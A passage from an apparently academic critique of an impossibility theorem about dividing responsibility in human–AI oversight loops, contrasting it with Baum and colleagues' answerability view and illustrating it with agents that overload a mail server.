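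Rare accidents cause the opposite problem. Suppose a well-maintained tyre bursts on an ordinary van, with no artificial agent involved, and injures a cyclist. If the chance of this was one in 100,000, the foreseeability condition limits each person's share to about 1/100,000, so the shares cannot add up to 1 unless some 100,000 people contributed. *The Accountability Horizon* says that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold, but this requires the members' probabilities to add up to at least 1. The paper infers that they do from a theory of legal causation, but the theory does not establish this.

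In the model, artificial agents can also hold shares of responsibility. If *A* is 0.4 in the loop made up of Clara and the software, the system is below the threshold, so responsibility can supposedly be complete. But Clara's share can be at most 0.6, so responsibility is complete only if the software's share is at least 0.4. If only humans can be responsible, responsibility in a loop with one human is incomplete whenever *A* is above zero.

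Finally, larger loops have higher thresholds, such as 0.9 for a loop of ten. Adding people would therefore make responsibility easier to allocate, although the problem of many hands suggests that adding people usually makes it harder.

### Which conditions the first proposal rejects

Even if the proof were sound, it would not refute Baum and colleagues, because they reject two of the four conditions it needs. The table compares all four conditions with the answerability Baum and colleagues propose, and with blame and compensation as people ordinarily understand them.

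| Condition | Answerability, as Baum and colleagues propose it | Blame | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Accepted: the person must have contributed to the harm | Usually holds | Can fail: an insurer may pay |
| Foreseeability | Rejected: an earlier chance to take precautions is enough | Roughly holds, if it includes what she should have known | Can fail: strict liability does not depend on it |
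| Non-vacuity | Accepted for harms within someone's role | Can fail: sometimes nobody is to blame | Holds if the law guarantees payment |
| Completeness | Rejected: two people can each be fully answerable | Can fail | Holds if the law covers the whole loss |

Together, attributability, foreseeability and completeness lead to a contradiction, but none of the three kinds of responsibility in the table needs all three conditions. The theorem's result depends on combining conditions that suit different kinds of responsibility.

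Tibebu and Shemtaga consider weakening completeness, but requiring any fixed minimum total only raises the threshold. If a loop of two had to allocate just half of the responsibility, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. They defend full completeness partly by citing joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers. But that rule makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole, which is closer to Kiener's view than to shares that add up to 1. They also accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome.

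The objection to naming a single overseer is fair when she had no effect on the outcome, because giving her a share of the responsibility would breach both attributability and foreseeability. An example is a manager whose name is on a form but who could never change the agent's settings. Clara chose to use the agent, wrote its rules and could take away its access, so the objection does not apply to her.

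Groups pose a practical problem that neither paper solves. When the two agents overload the mail server, Clara and the other research leader can each explain the rules they gave their agent. Both sets of rules may have been sensible, and neither leader may know why the agents kept replying. The server's administrator could get a full and honest answer from both leaders and still not know which of them should fix the problem. Baum and colleagues leave such cases to later work. Tibebu and Shemtaga would assign responsibility to coalitions instead of individuals, but they have not yet worked out how.
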